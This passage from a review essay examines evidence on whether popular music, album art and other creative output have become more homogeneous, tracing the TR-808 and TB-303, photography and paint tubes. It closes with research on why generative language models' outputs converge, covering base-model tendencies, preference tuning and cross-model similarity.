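Melodies came to have more notes, but the notes moved within a smaller range, and both pitch and rhythm became easier to predict. Five songs a year is a very small sample, and Hamilton and Pearce say that it cannot represent popular music in general. Flexer's survey of this research, *On computational approaches to Pop music culture* (2026), describes a much larger study that supports part of the result. In 145,912 vocal tracks from 1955 to 2010, the pitch of the singing also became less varied.

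Harmony has changed less. Serrà and colleagues found that musicians kept using the same combinations of pitches, in almost the same order of popularity, for more than fifty years. But songs moved between those combinations in fewer ways. One measure of this, the clustering coefficient, fell from 0.65 to 0.45. If songs often move between C and G, and between C and A minor, the coefficient measures how often they also move directly between G and A minor.

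Parmer and Ahn used the same dataset and found that the average complexity of pitch was roughly stable. Their result may differ from the network analysis because a network shows only whether musicians use a transition at all, while Parmer and Ahn's measure weights each transition by its frequency. If songwriters had abandoned hundreds of rare chord changes and kept the common ones, the network would be much sparser, but a typical song would be almost as hard to predict as before.

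Simplification may extend beyond popular music. In *Decoding the evolution of melodic and harmonic structure of Western music*, Di Marco, Loru and colleagues (2026) analysed MIDI files of about 20,000 pieces from nearly four centuries. They turned each piece into a network in which the points are notes and the links show how often one note follows another. A piece scores as more complex if it uses many different transitions rather than repeating a few. By this measure, classical music became less complex. Jazz became more complex in its early days, then declined and levelled off. Rock, pop, electronic music and hip hop stayed roughly flat, and classical music and jazz have now come close to their level. An earlier version of the paper, *Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025), reported the same trends.

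The MIDI files were not selected to represent musical history, which matters most for recent classical music. Pieces that depend on noise, sliding pitch or unusual timbres are difficult to put into MIDI. If people mostly transcribed the more tuneful works of the past seventy years, the fall in complexity could be smaller than it appears. The dates are also a weak point because Di Marco and colleagues used a language model to estimate when pieces from before 1980 first appeared, though they checked a sample of 100 dates by hand. They also found similar trends with two other measures of complexity.

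The score also depends on length. Playing a piece twice doubles the count of every transition and roughly halves the score, although the listener hears nothing new. This is reasonable if the aim is to penalise repetition, but it means a long piece can score lower than a short one with the same melodic ideas.

None of this shows that melodies have become more alike. A narrower range leaves less room for variety, since an eight-note tune can arrange seven pitches in about 5.8 million ways but five pitches in only about 390,000. Even the smaller number is far more than the number of songs on a chart, so songwriters could use simple melodies without using the same ones. To find out whether melodies have become more alike, researchers would have to measure the distance between the melodies of each year, as Parmer and Ahn did for recordings.

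### When averages fall and differences grow

Album covers show that average complexity can fall while variety grows. *Disc-Cover Complexity Trends in Music Illustrations from Sinatra to Swift* (Fracaro, Cecconello and colleagues, 2025) measured 46,399 covers from 75 years. One method was to compress each image file, because a plain image shrinks much more than an intricate one. Average complexity fell after 2010, but the gap between the covers a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the complexity ranking widened by about 11 per cent. Minimalist covers became more common, while other designers continued to make very elaborate ones.

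Fracaro and colleagues conclude that album covers have not become homogeneous. Their evidence supports this only in part. Two covers can be equally complex and look nothing alike, and a hundred copies of two designs could still have a wide spread of complexity. The researchers also added albums from twenty Billboard charts, including comedy, reggae and classical music, mainly to include recent releases. This broader mix could account for some of the extra spread.

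Complexity may also have moved from one part of the music to another. Hamilton and Pearce suggest that songwriters with access to millions of digital sounds may now put their inventiveness into timbre, and that a busy melody needs to be simple in other ways for listeners to follow it. Kirsty MacColl's last album, *Tropical Brainstorm*, for example, has simpler harmony than her earlier work but more variety in timbre and rhythm. Di Marco and colleagues also cite a study that found recent popular music more inharmonic than classical music, meaning that its overtones are less regularly spaced.

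Parmer and Ahn's results count against this explanation for the biggest hits. The complexity of timbre rose across the whole Million Song Dataset until the 1990s, but it barely changed among songs on the Hot 100. If hit-makers had moved their inventiveness from melody to timbre, the hits should have shown the increase too. Hamilton and Pearce rely on the recovery of timbral diversity after 1986, but diversity is a difference between songs, and their theory is about complexity within a song. Perhaps producers put more work into choosing a distinctive sound and then keep it for the whole song, which neither measure of complexity would detect.

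### Hits and other music

Charts cover only music that sold. In Parmer and Ahn's data, hits clustered more tightly around average complexity than randomly chosen songs did. A researcher who looks only at hits will therefore underestimate the variety of music available, and may miss new kinds that never become popular.

Using every available recording doesn't remove the problem. Flexer points out that such collections are convenience samples, made up of whatever researchers could get. The Million Song Dataset holds far fewer songs from the 1960s than from the 2000s, and the older songs it does hold are ones that were still in a digital catalogue decades later, so forgotten records from small labels may be missing. Because the dataset is so large, even a slight bias of this kind can produce a statistically significant trend.

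A chart also reflects the decisions of both musicians and audiences. The Eurovision Song Contest, in which countries compete with one song each, helps separate the two. *Breaking the Code* (2025) found that the entries have moved steadily towards pop, yet only around half of the winners since about 1970 have been pop songs. Musicians seem to have converged on pop even though audiences and juries did not increasingly reward it. However, national broadcasters choose most entries or organise their selection, so their caution may matter as much as the musicians' habits. The label "pop" can also cover very different songs.

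*Does digitization lead to the homogenization of cultural content?* (Bourreau, Moreau and Wikström, 2022) covers more recent years, using weekly charts from ten countries between 1990 and 2015. It measures how much the songs varied in ten attributes, including energy, tempo and duration. Variety fell in the years when iTunes and then YouTube were the leading new ways to get music, and rose significantly once streaming services such as Spotify arrived. People were using digital audio workstations throughout the 2000s and 2010s, so the software's presence alone cannot explain both the fall and the rise.

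While individual charts became more varied, charts in different countries may have become more alike. In *The Sound of Streaming*, Wohlrabe and Wolf (2026) compared American and German hits from 1977 to 2025. Since the mid-2010s, the sound of the two charts has increasingly changed in step, especially in features that depend on production. This was partly because the same songs charted in both countries, but songs that charted in only one country also became more alike.

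Germans might at first listen to styles A and B, and Americans to C and D. If people in both countries later listen to all four, each national chart gains two styles and no style disappears, but both charts now contain the same styles. Whether this counts as homogenisation depends on whether the comparison is within countries or between them. Two countries are also too few to show what has happened worldwide.

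### What the dip of the 1980s suggests

The low point around 1986 is the best case in these data for blaming a tool. Mauch and colleagues traced it to the spread of two groups of timbres. One group, aggressive, percussive drums, became steadily more common until 1990, as drum machines and gated reverb spread. Gated reverb is an echo that stops abruptly, and Phil Collins made it famous with "In the Air Tonight" in 1981. The DX7's electric piano was also common among the number-one songs of 1986.

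The other group was loud, energetic guitars. It had first peaked in 1966, before producers could buy a modern drum machine, and its second peak, in 1985, coincided with the success of stadium rock bands such as Mötley Crüe. A fashion for an old instrument therefore helped to produce the dip. Mauch and colleagues did not investigate causes, and their figures do not show how much of the narrowing would have happened without the new drum sounds.

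The recovery is harder to reconcile with the homogenisation argument. Aggressive drums became less common in the charts after 1990, although drum machines had not become scarce or expensive. Rap, with its bright, speech-like timbres, was the main source of the new variety, and many rap producers used drum machines. If 1986 was a local optimum for timbre, musicians left it within a few years without having to give up electronic equipment.

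Tempo did not recover in the same way. The hits in Carter and von Appen's sample were even steadier in 1995 than in 1986. Mauch and colleagues measured only harmony and timbre, so they could not have detected this. Charts can therefore become more diverse in the features researchers measure while staying uniform in others.

The contrast probably arises because musicians gain more from an unusual sound than from a flexible tempo. Listeners easily notice an unfamiliar drum sound, and it doesn't make the recording harder to edit, whereas a flexible tempo does, and many listeners would not notice it. Tools may therefore have their most lasting effect on features where doing something different takes the musician more time and attracts little attention. This explanation fits timbre and tempo, but two features are not enough to test it.

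### Separating tools from other causes

Hamilton and Pearce suggest that digital audio workstations might explain the melodic change of the mid-1990s, though they call this speculation and mention the influence of hip hop as another possibility. Major studios adopted the software early in that decade, and its loops make it easy to repeat a phrase. The dates fit, but melodies had been getting simpler since the 1950s, and the first sudden change came in about 1975, long before studios had workstations. The software therefore at most sped up an existing trend.

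The results for different genres also don't support a simple explanation based on studio tools. Electronic music and hip hop depend on these tools more than almost any other music, yet Di Marco and colleagues found no overall decline in their melodic and harmonic complexity. They found the decline in classical music and jazz, where composers and players have generally relied on the studio much less. However, electronic music and hip hop may have been melodically and harmonically simple from the beginning, which would leave them little room to decline.

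Lyrics have changed as well. Flexer describes a study of more than 350,000 English-language songs in which lyrics became simpler in vocabulary and structure between 1970 and 2020. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) reports that lyrics at an Italian song festival were more similar to one another in recent decades than in the festival's first years. If simpler words and simpler tunes have a common cause, it is probably something broader than equipment, such as the way people listen, because a drum machine does not limit a songwriter's vocabulary. Equipment could still have some effect on lyrics, since a producer who loops a chorus also repeats its words.

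Commercial incentives can make music more or less alike even when the tools stay the same. Serrà and colleagues found that the median loudness of recordings rose by about 9 decibels between 1955 and 2010, perhaps because record companies wanted their songs to stand out in broadcasts. Wohlrabe and Wolf found that this trend reversed in the streaming era, although engineers still had the equipment to make loud records. Many streaming services play songs at a similar volume, which removes much of the advantage of a loud recording and may explain the reversal.

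The number of artists who reach the charts may also matter. Singh and Nakamura also studied the melodies of the top twenty Japanese songs of each year from 1950 to 2019. Melodies in one large group, based on the major scale, became more alike between the 1990s and the 2010s. The number of different artists in the charts fell from 103 in the 1990s to 32 in the 2010s, when each had about six hits on average. Singh and Nakamura attribute the growing similarity to this fall. They did not test their explanation against others, but 32 artists would plausibly produce less varied melodies than 103, whatever instruments they used.

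Kullick and Petry (2025) apply Adorno and his colleagues' critique of the culture industry to streaming platforms and the financial thinking behind them. If they are right, critics who blame presets and loops for musical sameness are blaming the wrong technology. But Bourreau and colleagues found that variety in the charts rose when streaming arrived, so the platforms' effect on sameness is also disputed.

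To separate these causes, researchers need a change that reached some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their music. George and Peukert (2016), in *YouTube Decade*, used a dispute that had kept official music videos off YouTube in Germany since 2009. By comparing Germany with Austria and the United States, they found that access to the videos increased the overlap with American charts. The videos were a means of distribution, but the same approach could work for a studio tool. If historians could establish when individual studios bought their first workstation, they could compare melodies recorded in those that switched early with melodies from those still using tape. A gap that opened when the early studios switched, and closed when the others followed, would be much stronger evidence of the workstation's effect than a trend in the charts.

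## How new tools have widened music and painting

Chart data can show whether music became more alike, but not what musicians would have made with the old equipment. The strongest case against the homogenisation argument is that some styles could not have existed without new tools. Musicians have used machines in ways their designers did not expect, and electronics have produced sounds that no earlier instrument could make. Cheap equipment has also opened music to people whom no record company would have paid to record. These changes can widen an art even if most users only use the presets.

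### The TR-808's long bass drum

The Japanese company Roland released the TR-808 drum machine in 1980 for musicians who wanted a rhythm section without hiring one. It cost about $1,200, while an American rival, the LM-1, cost $5,000 and played short recordings of real drums. Roland considered the memory chips needed to store such recordings too expensive, so its engineers generated the drum sounds with analogue circuits.

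Werner, Abel and Smith (2014), in *A Physically-Informed, Circuit-Bendable, Digital Model of the Roland TR-808*, explain how the bass drum works. A pulse lasting a thousandth of a second strikes a filter circuit, which rings at its own frequency, much as a bell does after a blow. The frequency is

f = 1 / (2π√(R₁R₂C₁C₂))

Here the Rs are electrical resistances and the Cs are capacitances. The drum normally rings at about 49.5 hertz, close to the lowest G on a piano. For the first six milliseconds, another circuit cuts R₁ to less than a quarter of its value, which more than doubles the frequency and gives the drum its punch. A decay knob controls how much of the output feeds back into the filter. A little feedback produces a fairly realistic thud, while a lot produces a deep tone that lasts for seconds and falls slightly in pitch.

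Hip-hop producers liked the long tone of the 808 kick drum and began to tune it, so that one sound could serve as both kick drum and bass. Later they loaded it into samplers and played whole bass lines on it. Some no longer use it as a kick drum. *Methods for pitch analysis in contemporary popular music* (2025) describes a team of producers who use 808-style sounds for their bass parts and take their kick drums from other sources.

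It is debatable whether this was a misuse of the machine. Roland's *The Future Is Still 808* (2026) gives the goal as realistic drums. In RC-808's *Episodes of the Mid-O Series*, the project's chief engineer recalls that he wanted a drum synthesizer that let people create sounds to their own taste. He had to leave out most of the controls because of cost and space, but he kept the decay knob as evidence of that aim, although some colleagues thought it went too far. The laboratory's cheap loudspeakers could not reproduce the deepest bass, so none of the engineers heard the knob's full effect. He was writing almost forty years later, but if he is right, Roland deliberately left room for experiment without knowing what people would find.

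Roland sold about 12,000 TR-808 drum machines before it stopped production. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The TR-808 Drum Machine Changed the Sound of Pop Music Forever*, used ones cost $100 or less by the mid-1980s. These low prices help to explain why so many young producers owned an 808 by then, but they came too late to explain the first important records made with it, such as Marvin Gaye's "Sexual Healing" and Afrika Bambaataa's "Planet Rock", both from 1982.

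The 808's bass drum also benefited later from digital audio, because engineers no longer had to reduce the lowest frequencies on records to protect amplifiers and loudspeakers. Deruty (2024), in *Harmonic and Transposition Constraints Arising from the Use of the Roland TR-808*, concludes that recordings did not fully reproduce the 808's bass drum until the end of the 1990s. Trap, a style of rap built around that sound, reached the mainstream charts after 2009.

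### The TB-303 and acid house

Roland designed the TB-303, released in the early 1980s, to imitate a bass guitar for keyboard players and guitarists who had no bassist. It generates an electronic wave with many overtones and passes it through a filter. One knob sets the frequency above which the filter removes overtones, and another, called resonance, emphasises the frequencies near that point. Two more set how far the filter opens on each note and how quickly it closes. The player enters a short pattern, which the machine repeats. She has to enter the pitches separately from their durations, so she can easily program a bass line she didn't intend.

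The 303 did not sound much like a bass guitar and sold badly. In Chicago in the mid-1980s, a young musician known as Spanky bought one second-hand for $40, according to DJ Mag's *Game Changers*. He couldn't work out how to program it and asked his friend DJ Pierre for help. Pierre recalls in The Fader's *Back to the Phuture* (2014) that he started turning the knobs while the machine played, and that the two liked the result so much that they gave up trying to write a proper bass line. Their group, Phuture, recorded "Acid Tracks", which gave acid house its name. In the track, a five-note figure repeats for more than eleven minutes while its timbre keeps changing.

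In an ordinary bass part, the notes change and the timbre stays much the same, but Phuture did the reverse. Like the producers who set Auto-Tune to its fastest speed, they used a control meant for adjustment as part of the performance. Trask (1989), in *The Bass Race*, thought the 303's own resonance was too weak for some of the sounds on the record and suspected that Phuture had added another filter. Pierre mentions only the 303, but the idea of playing the filter would be the same either way.

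The DJ Ron Hardy played the track four times in one night at a Chicago club. Pierre remembers it clearing the floor the first two times and people going wild by the fourth. This is one man's memory of his own success, but it fits the experiments in which repetition increased liking. Repeated exposure can therefore help a strange new style as well as an established one, if someone is willing to play it again after it fails.

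### New material and the inharmonicity study

Musicians made the most of the 808 and the 303, which were limited machines, but other tools greatly extended the range of available sounds. Multitrack recording lets one guitarist layer dozens of her own parts. A synthesizer doesn't need a string or a column of air to vibrate, so its overtones can have almost any frequencies. A sampler records a sound as numbers and replays it at different speeds. Doubling the speed raises the sound by an octave and halves its length, so a musician can play a tune using a recording of a door slamming. She can also build a track from pieces of other people's records, as Public Enemy did in the late 1980s with sirens, scraps of radio and constantly changing drums.

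Deruty, Meredith and Lattner (2023), in *The evolution of inharmonicity and noisiness in contemporary popular music*, tried to measure how far popular music has moved from the sounds of traditional instruments. A sung note or a violin note is nearly harmonic, with overtones close to whole multiples of one frequency. A bell is inharmonic, and the hiss of a cymbal is noise, with energy spread over all frequencies.

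They analysed 30,435 tracks released between 1961 and 2022, taken from the albums rated highest for each year on the website Best Ever Albums. For comparison they used 10,800 orchestral and opera tracks, 4,600 piano tracks and 1,000 pieces of musique concrète, a kind of experimental music that composers assemble from recorded sounds. Their first measure was

I = 1 − max r(τ)

Here r(τ) is how closely a sound matches a copy of itself delayed by τ, leaving out the very short delays at which any sound matches itself. A steady harmonic note at 200 hertz repeats exactly every five milliseconds, so r reaches 1 and I is 0. Pure noise never repeats, so I is close to 1. Noise and inharmonic overtones both raise I, so telling them apart required a second measure, of how little individual frequencies stand out from their neighbours.

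In the early 1960s, popular music was only slightly more inharmonic than orchestral music. Its inharmonicity rose quickly until 1972, without an increase in noise. Both rose from 1972 to 1986 and have declined moderately since. Recent popular music is about as noisy as orchestral music but still much more inharmonic. An orchestra has many more players than a typical band, so the number of sound sources can't explain the difference. Deruty and colleagues suggest that the cause is multitracking and heavy studio processing. In one extreme case, the guitar chord at the end of My Bloody Valentine's "Sometimes" (1991) is more inharmonic than most church bells.

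The differences between tracks matter more for homogenisation than the averages do. On these two measures, popular tracks have varied more than orchestral ones since 1974. Deruty and colleagues found no sign of the narrowing range of timbres that Serrà and colleagues had reported. Like the rise in chart diversity after 1986, these findings are hard to reconcile with steady homogenisation.

The comparison with orchestral music has several weaknesses. The orchestral tracks stop in the early twentieth century, before many composers began to write for noise and unusual techniques, and some are different performances of the same piece. The popular tracks come from albums that listeners rate highly today, and these may be more adventurous than the average release. The study also didn't record which tools each track used, so the link to the studio is inferred from the dates and from examples such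 as My Bloody Valentine. The study does show that acclaimed popular music has come to include sounds that orchestral instruments rarely produce, and it is hard to see how this could have happened without electronics.

### Musicians whom labels would have refused

In *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (2017), the economist Joel Waldfogel cites an industry estimate that launching a new artist's album in the traditional way cost about $1 million. By then, a musician could make a passable recording with an inexpensive microphone and a computer, and put a song on iTunes for about $10.

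His argument depends on how badly record companies predict success. Suppose a company needs to sell 50,000 copies of an album to cover its costs, and its guesses are often wrong by 40,000 in either direction. It turns down a band that it expects to sell 20,000 copies but that might have sold 60,000. If costs fall so far that 10,000 copies are enough, somebody will release the album. Cheaper recording therefore adds some hits as well as weaker sellers, whereas if companies predicted sales perfectly, it would add only albums that sold worse than all the existing ones.

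The number of new songs in the MusicBrainz database rose from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007. Waldfogel first judged their quality by combining a few dozen critics' lists of the best music of all time and counting the entries from each year. He then used radio airplay from 2004 to 2008 and several decades of sales awards, adjusting both for age because people generally prefer newer music. For example, if stations usually play two-year-old songs half as often as new ones, but in 2005 they played songs from 2003 at 70 per cent of the rate of new ones, 2003 would count as a good year.

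After 1999, when file sharing began to cut deeply into the industry's revenue, the critics' index stayed flat while the airplay and sales indices rose. Independent labels' share of top-selling albums grew from about 12 per cent in 2000 to 35 per cent in 2010. Waldfogel treats these labels' releases as the ones major companies would have expected to fail. He and Luis Aguiar estimated that consumers gained about twenty times as much from the new releases as they would have if companies could predict success perfectly.

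The critics' lists are a weak test because a list of 500 albums stays the same length however many good albums exist. The growth of independent labels is better evidence that outsiders entered the music industry, though some of that growth may reflect the decline of the major record companies. Distribution and promotion also became cheaper, so home recording explains only part of the change.

The main limitation of Waldfogel's evidence on homogenisation is that he measured how much people liked the music, not how much it varied. Bourreau and colleagues found that the charts became less varied in the iTunes and YouTube years, which overlap with the period in which Waldfogel found rising quality. Thousands of new bands can produce better songs in existing styles. Outsiders may bring new styles, as Phuture did, but a larger number of outsiders doesn't guarantee this.

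More releases don't always bring a large benefit. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025 as language models spread, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-generated text. Average ratings and use fell, and readers gained only modestly. In music, many of the newcomers were people whom companies had wrongly rejected, whereas the AI-assisted books were generally less popular, mostly because of which authors chose to use AI.

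Cheap entry into creative work may also reduce skill. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) found that creative workers' total earnings rose while their average earnings fell. The average may have fallen simply because more part-timers joined. But if it has become harder to earn a living from music, fewer people can afford years of full-time practice.

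### Photography and the portrait miniature

An older example comes from painting, where photography took over work that had employed many artists. Before photography, people who wanted a small likeness of a relative could commission a miniature, often in watercolour on ivory. Louis Daguerre's process for making photographs on metal plates became public in 1839, and portrait studios opened in New York and London within two years. In his 1931 *Little History of Photography*, the critic Walter Benjamin called the portrait miniature, not landscape painting, photography's real victim. He wrote that most miniature painters had become professional photographers by about 1840, which is too early, since the first studios were only just opening. But over the following decades many miniaturists did take up the camera or colour photographs by hand, and the miniature trade shrank.

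Photography deskilled miniature painting in the sense that fewer newcomers learned it. The skill did not disappear completely, and enthusiasts founded a society to revive it in the 1890s. Photography also gave portraits to families who could never have paid a painter. Yet many of the cheap studio portraits that became popular around 1860 were the same small size and used the same few poses, with a column or a curtain behind the sitter.

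Photography may have made abstract painting easier to accept by reducing the demand for painted likenesses. The French critic André Bazin went further in 1945, arguing that photography had released painting from its obsession with likeness. In the decades after photography was introduced in 1839, however, the Pre-Raphaelites in England and many academic painters in France made their pictures more detailed. Abstract painting arrived only around 1910, and the gap of seventy years leaves room for many other causes. Wassily Kandinsky, one of the pioneers of abstraction, justified it by appealing to spiritual expression and the example of music.

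Historians also disagree about how much photography influenced Impressionism. In *Art and Photography* (1968), Aaron Scharf argued that painters had borrowed from photographs, pointing to figures cut off by the frame in Edgar Degas's work and to the blurred pedestrians in Claude Monet's *Boulevard des Capucines*. Kirk Varnedoe replied in 1980 that few photographs of the period looked like that, and that painters had other models. Japanese prints, for example, also cut figures off at the edge. In *Before Photography* (1981), Peter Galassi showed that painters were already making casual, off-centre views before 1839, which suggests that this way of composing pictures predated photography. Most of Degas's own surviving photographs date from the 1890s, long after he had developed his style. Photography may have encouraged the Impressionists to compose this way, but it is unlikely to have given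 them the idea.

### Paint in tubes

Painters used to keep oil paint in small bladders, which they pierced to squeeze out the paint and could not reseal properly. In 1841 John Goffe Rand, an American portrait painter living in London, patented a collapsible metal tube that could be closed after use. Artists could now carry many colours outdoors. Auguste Renoir's son Jean recalled his father saying that without tubes "there would have been no Cézanne, no Monet, no Sisley or Pissarro".

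Renoir's claim is too strong, although he knew the practical difficulties better than any historian. John Constable and Camille Corot were both making oil sketches outdoors by the 1820s, without tubes. The Impressionists held their first group exhibition in 1874, thirty-three years after the tube was patented. They also had bright new pigments and railways that took them to the countryside. Monet often finished his pictures in the studio. Tubes made it practical to paint outdoors more often and on a larger scale, but the painters themselves decided to exhibit the results as finished pictures.

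A tube of paint also differs from a preset in that it saved painters the trouble of grinding and storing colours without influencing where they put them. It made sunsets, railway stations and portraits easier to paint outdoors by roughly the same amount. The homogenisation argument applies to tools that help with some styles more than others, which a tube of paint hardly does.

### When tools widen a field

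These stories are all about successes. If fifty unpopular instruments end up in junk shops and musicians find new uses for three, a history of those three will make rediscovery look almost inevitable. The TR-606, a small drum machine that Roland sold as the 303's companion, had seen no comparable revival by 1989. Early uses of the right instruments can also go largely unnoticed. In 1982 the Bombay session musician Charanjit Singh combined an 808 and a 303 on an album of Indian ragas with a disco beat. Many listeners today think it sounds much like acid house, but it sold poorly, and few people outside India had heard of it before its 2010 reissue.

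A new sound that breaks old habits can also become a habit. Acid house took dance music in a new direction, but by February 1989 Trask was complaining of a flood of acid records that had copied the sound of the 303 without exploring what made "Acid Tracks" interesting.

A tool that widens one feature of music may narrow another. The producer Scott Storch advises changing a song's key to suit the 808 bass drum, because loudspeakers reproduce its lowest notes poorly. Deruty calculated that when the drum moves from its natural G down to the D below, the fundamental loses about 6.3 decibels in a typical studio loudspeaker and another 5.5 in the listener's ear. Distortion reduces the problem by adding overtones, but a producer may keep the bass on a few notes to avoid jumps in volume. Deruty thinks that keeping to a few bass notes could limit the variety of chords, though nobody has counted the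 chords in songs with and without an 808. Rhythm may narrow in a similar way. Roger Linn, who invented the LM-1 drum machine, says in Dalla Riva (2025), *Stick To The Beat*, that many people simply used the four-beat patterns that came with his early machines.

Still, these cases suggest that a tool is likely to widen a field only if its users can push it beyond its intended purpose and hear the result at once. Players could do this on the 303 by turning several knobs while a pattern ran, whereas DX7 owners had to select and change one number at a time. The 606 let users set each drum's volume but hardly alter its sound, which may be one reason it remained a minor instrument. A single comparison can't prove that such controls matter, but comparing a larger number of cheap machines with and without them would be a fair test.

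The tool must also reach people with different backgrounds who have time to play with it. A $40 Roland TB-303 suited an evening of aimless knob-turning better than a studio that charged by the hour. DJ Pierre had repaired watches as a child, and he knew from DJing what dancers might respond to. He did not know how to program the 303 as its manual described, and this helped him, because a competent user would have programmed an ordinary bass line and stopped there. He now thinks knowledge can trap musicians, who end up "climbing in the box" without noticing.

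Phuture's example complicates the premise about skill loss. The group did not need conventional training to leave the prevailing style, but they did need an ear for music developed away from the TB-303 synthesiser. If every newcomer learned music from the same tool, fewer would have that outside experience, even if they could still use the tool in ways its makers did not intend.

Finally, a new style needs an audience that will tolerate it while it is still unfamiliar. Hardy could play "Acid Tracks" four times in one night at his club. Singh had similar machines several years earlier but no club like Hardy's.

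## Why the outputs of generative models resemble one another

A generative model has a far wider range than a TB-303 or a DX7, because a user can ask it for almost anything in a sentence. Yet when many people make the same short request, they often get similar answers, even from different companies' models. This is partly because of how models learn and partly because of how developers tune them afterwards.

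### Learning what is likely

A language model learns from a huge body of text to estimate how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next. To write, it picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. If 60 in every 100 human sentences beginning "Time is a" continued with "river", a well-trained model would write "river" about 60 per cent of the time.

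A language model's writing can be less varied than its sources partly because many users type the same few words and so give it the same starting point, whereas human writers come to a sentence from different lives and different preceding paragraphs. Common settings also make unusual words rarer. Top-p discards the least likely words, often those that make up the last 10 per cent of the probability. Temperature, when set below 1, makes likely words even likelier.

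In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied base models, which are trained to continue text and have had no further tuning. When they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to complete a metaphor about time, it produced varied comparisons, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, to imitate a chatbot, 87 per cent of the metaphors compared time to a river. Two base models from 2025, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, compared it to a thief instead, in 85 and 76 per cent of cases. The tendency to repeat one answer was evidently present before any tuning, and imitating a chatbot was enough to produce it.

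### Tuning on people's ratings

Developers usually turn a base model into a chatbot by training it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They then often use preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give answers like those people rated highly. Some loss of variety is intentional. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) points out that users want the same answer every time they ask for the capital of France, but not every time they ask for a story.

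Raters also tend to like familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they favour answers that a base model considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A standard description of preference tuning shows what it does:

new share ∝ old share × exp(r / β)

After training on ratings, an answer's share of the model's output is proportional to its old share times exp(r/β), where r is the reward the answer receives from the ratings and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose a model writes five styles of song that raters consider equally good, but the raters slightly prefer what is familiar, so that r equals β times the natural logarithm of a style's old share. Then exp(r/β) equals the old share, and the new share is proportional to the square of the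 old share.

| Style (invented figures) | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Love ballad | 40 | 60.2 |
| Party song | 25 | 23.5 |
| Break-up song | 15 | 8.5 |
| Protest song | 12 | 5.4 |
| Sea shanty | 8 | 2.4 |

The effective number of styles falls from 4.3 to 3.0. The chance that two users get the same style rises from 27 to 43 per cent, although no rater disliked sea shanties.

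Averaging the ratings can narrow the output even without typicality bias, because it discards differences in taste. If half the raters give a bold design 5 out of 5 and the others give it 1, it averages 3 and loses to a bland design that everyone rates 3.5. Professional designers do disagree in this way. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals judged the output of image, video and code models from 2025 and 2026. They agreed more about whether a design followed the request than about its visual appeal. One found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

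### Where the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of Olmo 3 7B's outputs at each stage of tuning, using intermediate versions released by its developers. They gave each version 15 kinds of task and compared the meanings of 16 answers to each request. The Think line of models reasons at length before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly.

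| Change in variety, as % of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Preference tuning therefore accounted for only part of the loss, and very little of it in Think. Think may have lost so much variety when trained on example answers because its examples came from only two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A third line kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety. It skipped both kinds of tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at set tasks.

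In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, even as the vocabulary became more varied. A reader who noticed only the wording could miss the change. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The third line of models kept nearly all its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons.

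Some of the lost variety was probably worthless, because a story can be bad in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues could separate out this worthless variety only on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent remained on one programming test. Stories have no correct answers, so this method doesn't work for them.

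Fortier and colleagues think tuning mostly reveals and strengthens tendencies that a base model already has. They trained the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about time, and it still came to favour comparing time to a river. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model adopted an implausible metaphor only after training on five to seven copies of it. Adding one example of a comparison that was already the most common raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic.

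Variety could still fall sharply during tuning. In the example of the five song styles, tuning creates nothing new and only enlarges the share of what was already common. But the most common metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the tuned one, so tuning can also affect which habit dominates. Tuning doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* found that some models were more varied than the human writing they were supposed to match, and that further training could correct either too much variety or too little.

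### The Artificial Hivemind

Companies train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, and sometimes on one another's output. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on answers from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 and from several of OpenAI's GPT models. Shared sources could explain why the three base models studied by Fortier and colleagues all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But the models differed on nostalgia, which they compared to a time machine, a blanket and a ghost respectively. Fortier and colleagues did not examine the training texts, so the cause of the agreement is still uncertain.

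The best-known study of such agreement is by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They tested more than 70 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and reported 25 in detail. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings u and v of two answers by their cosine similarity:

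cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the answers have little in common. If the lists were only two numbers long, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96.

In 79 per cent of pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers to that request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

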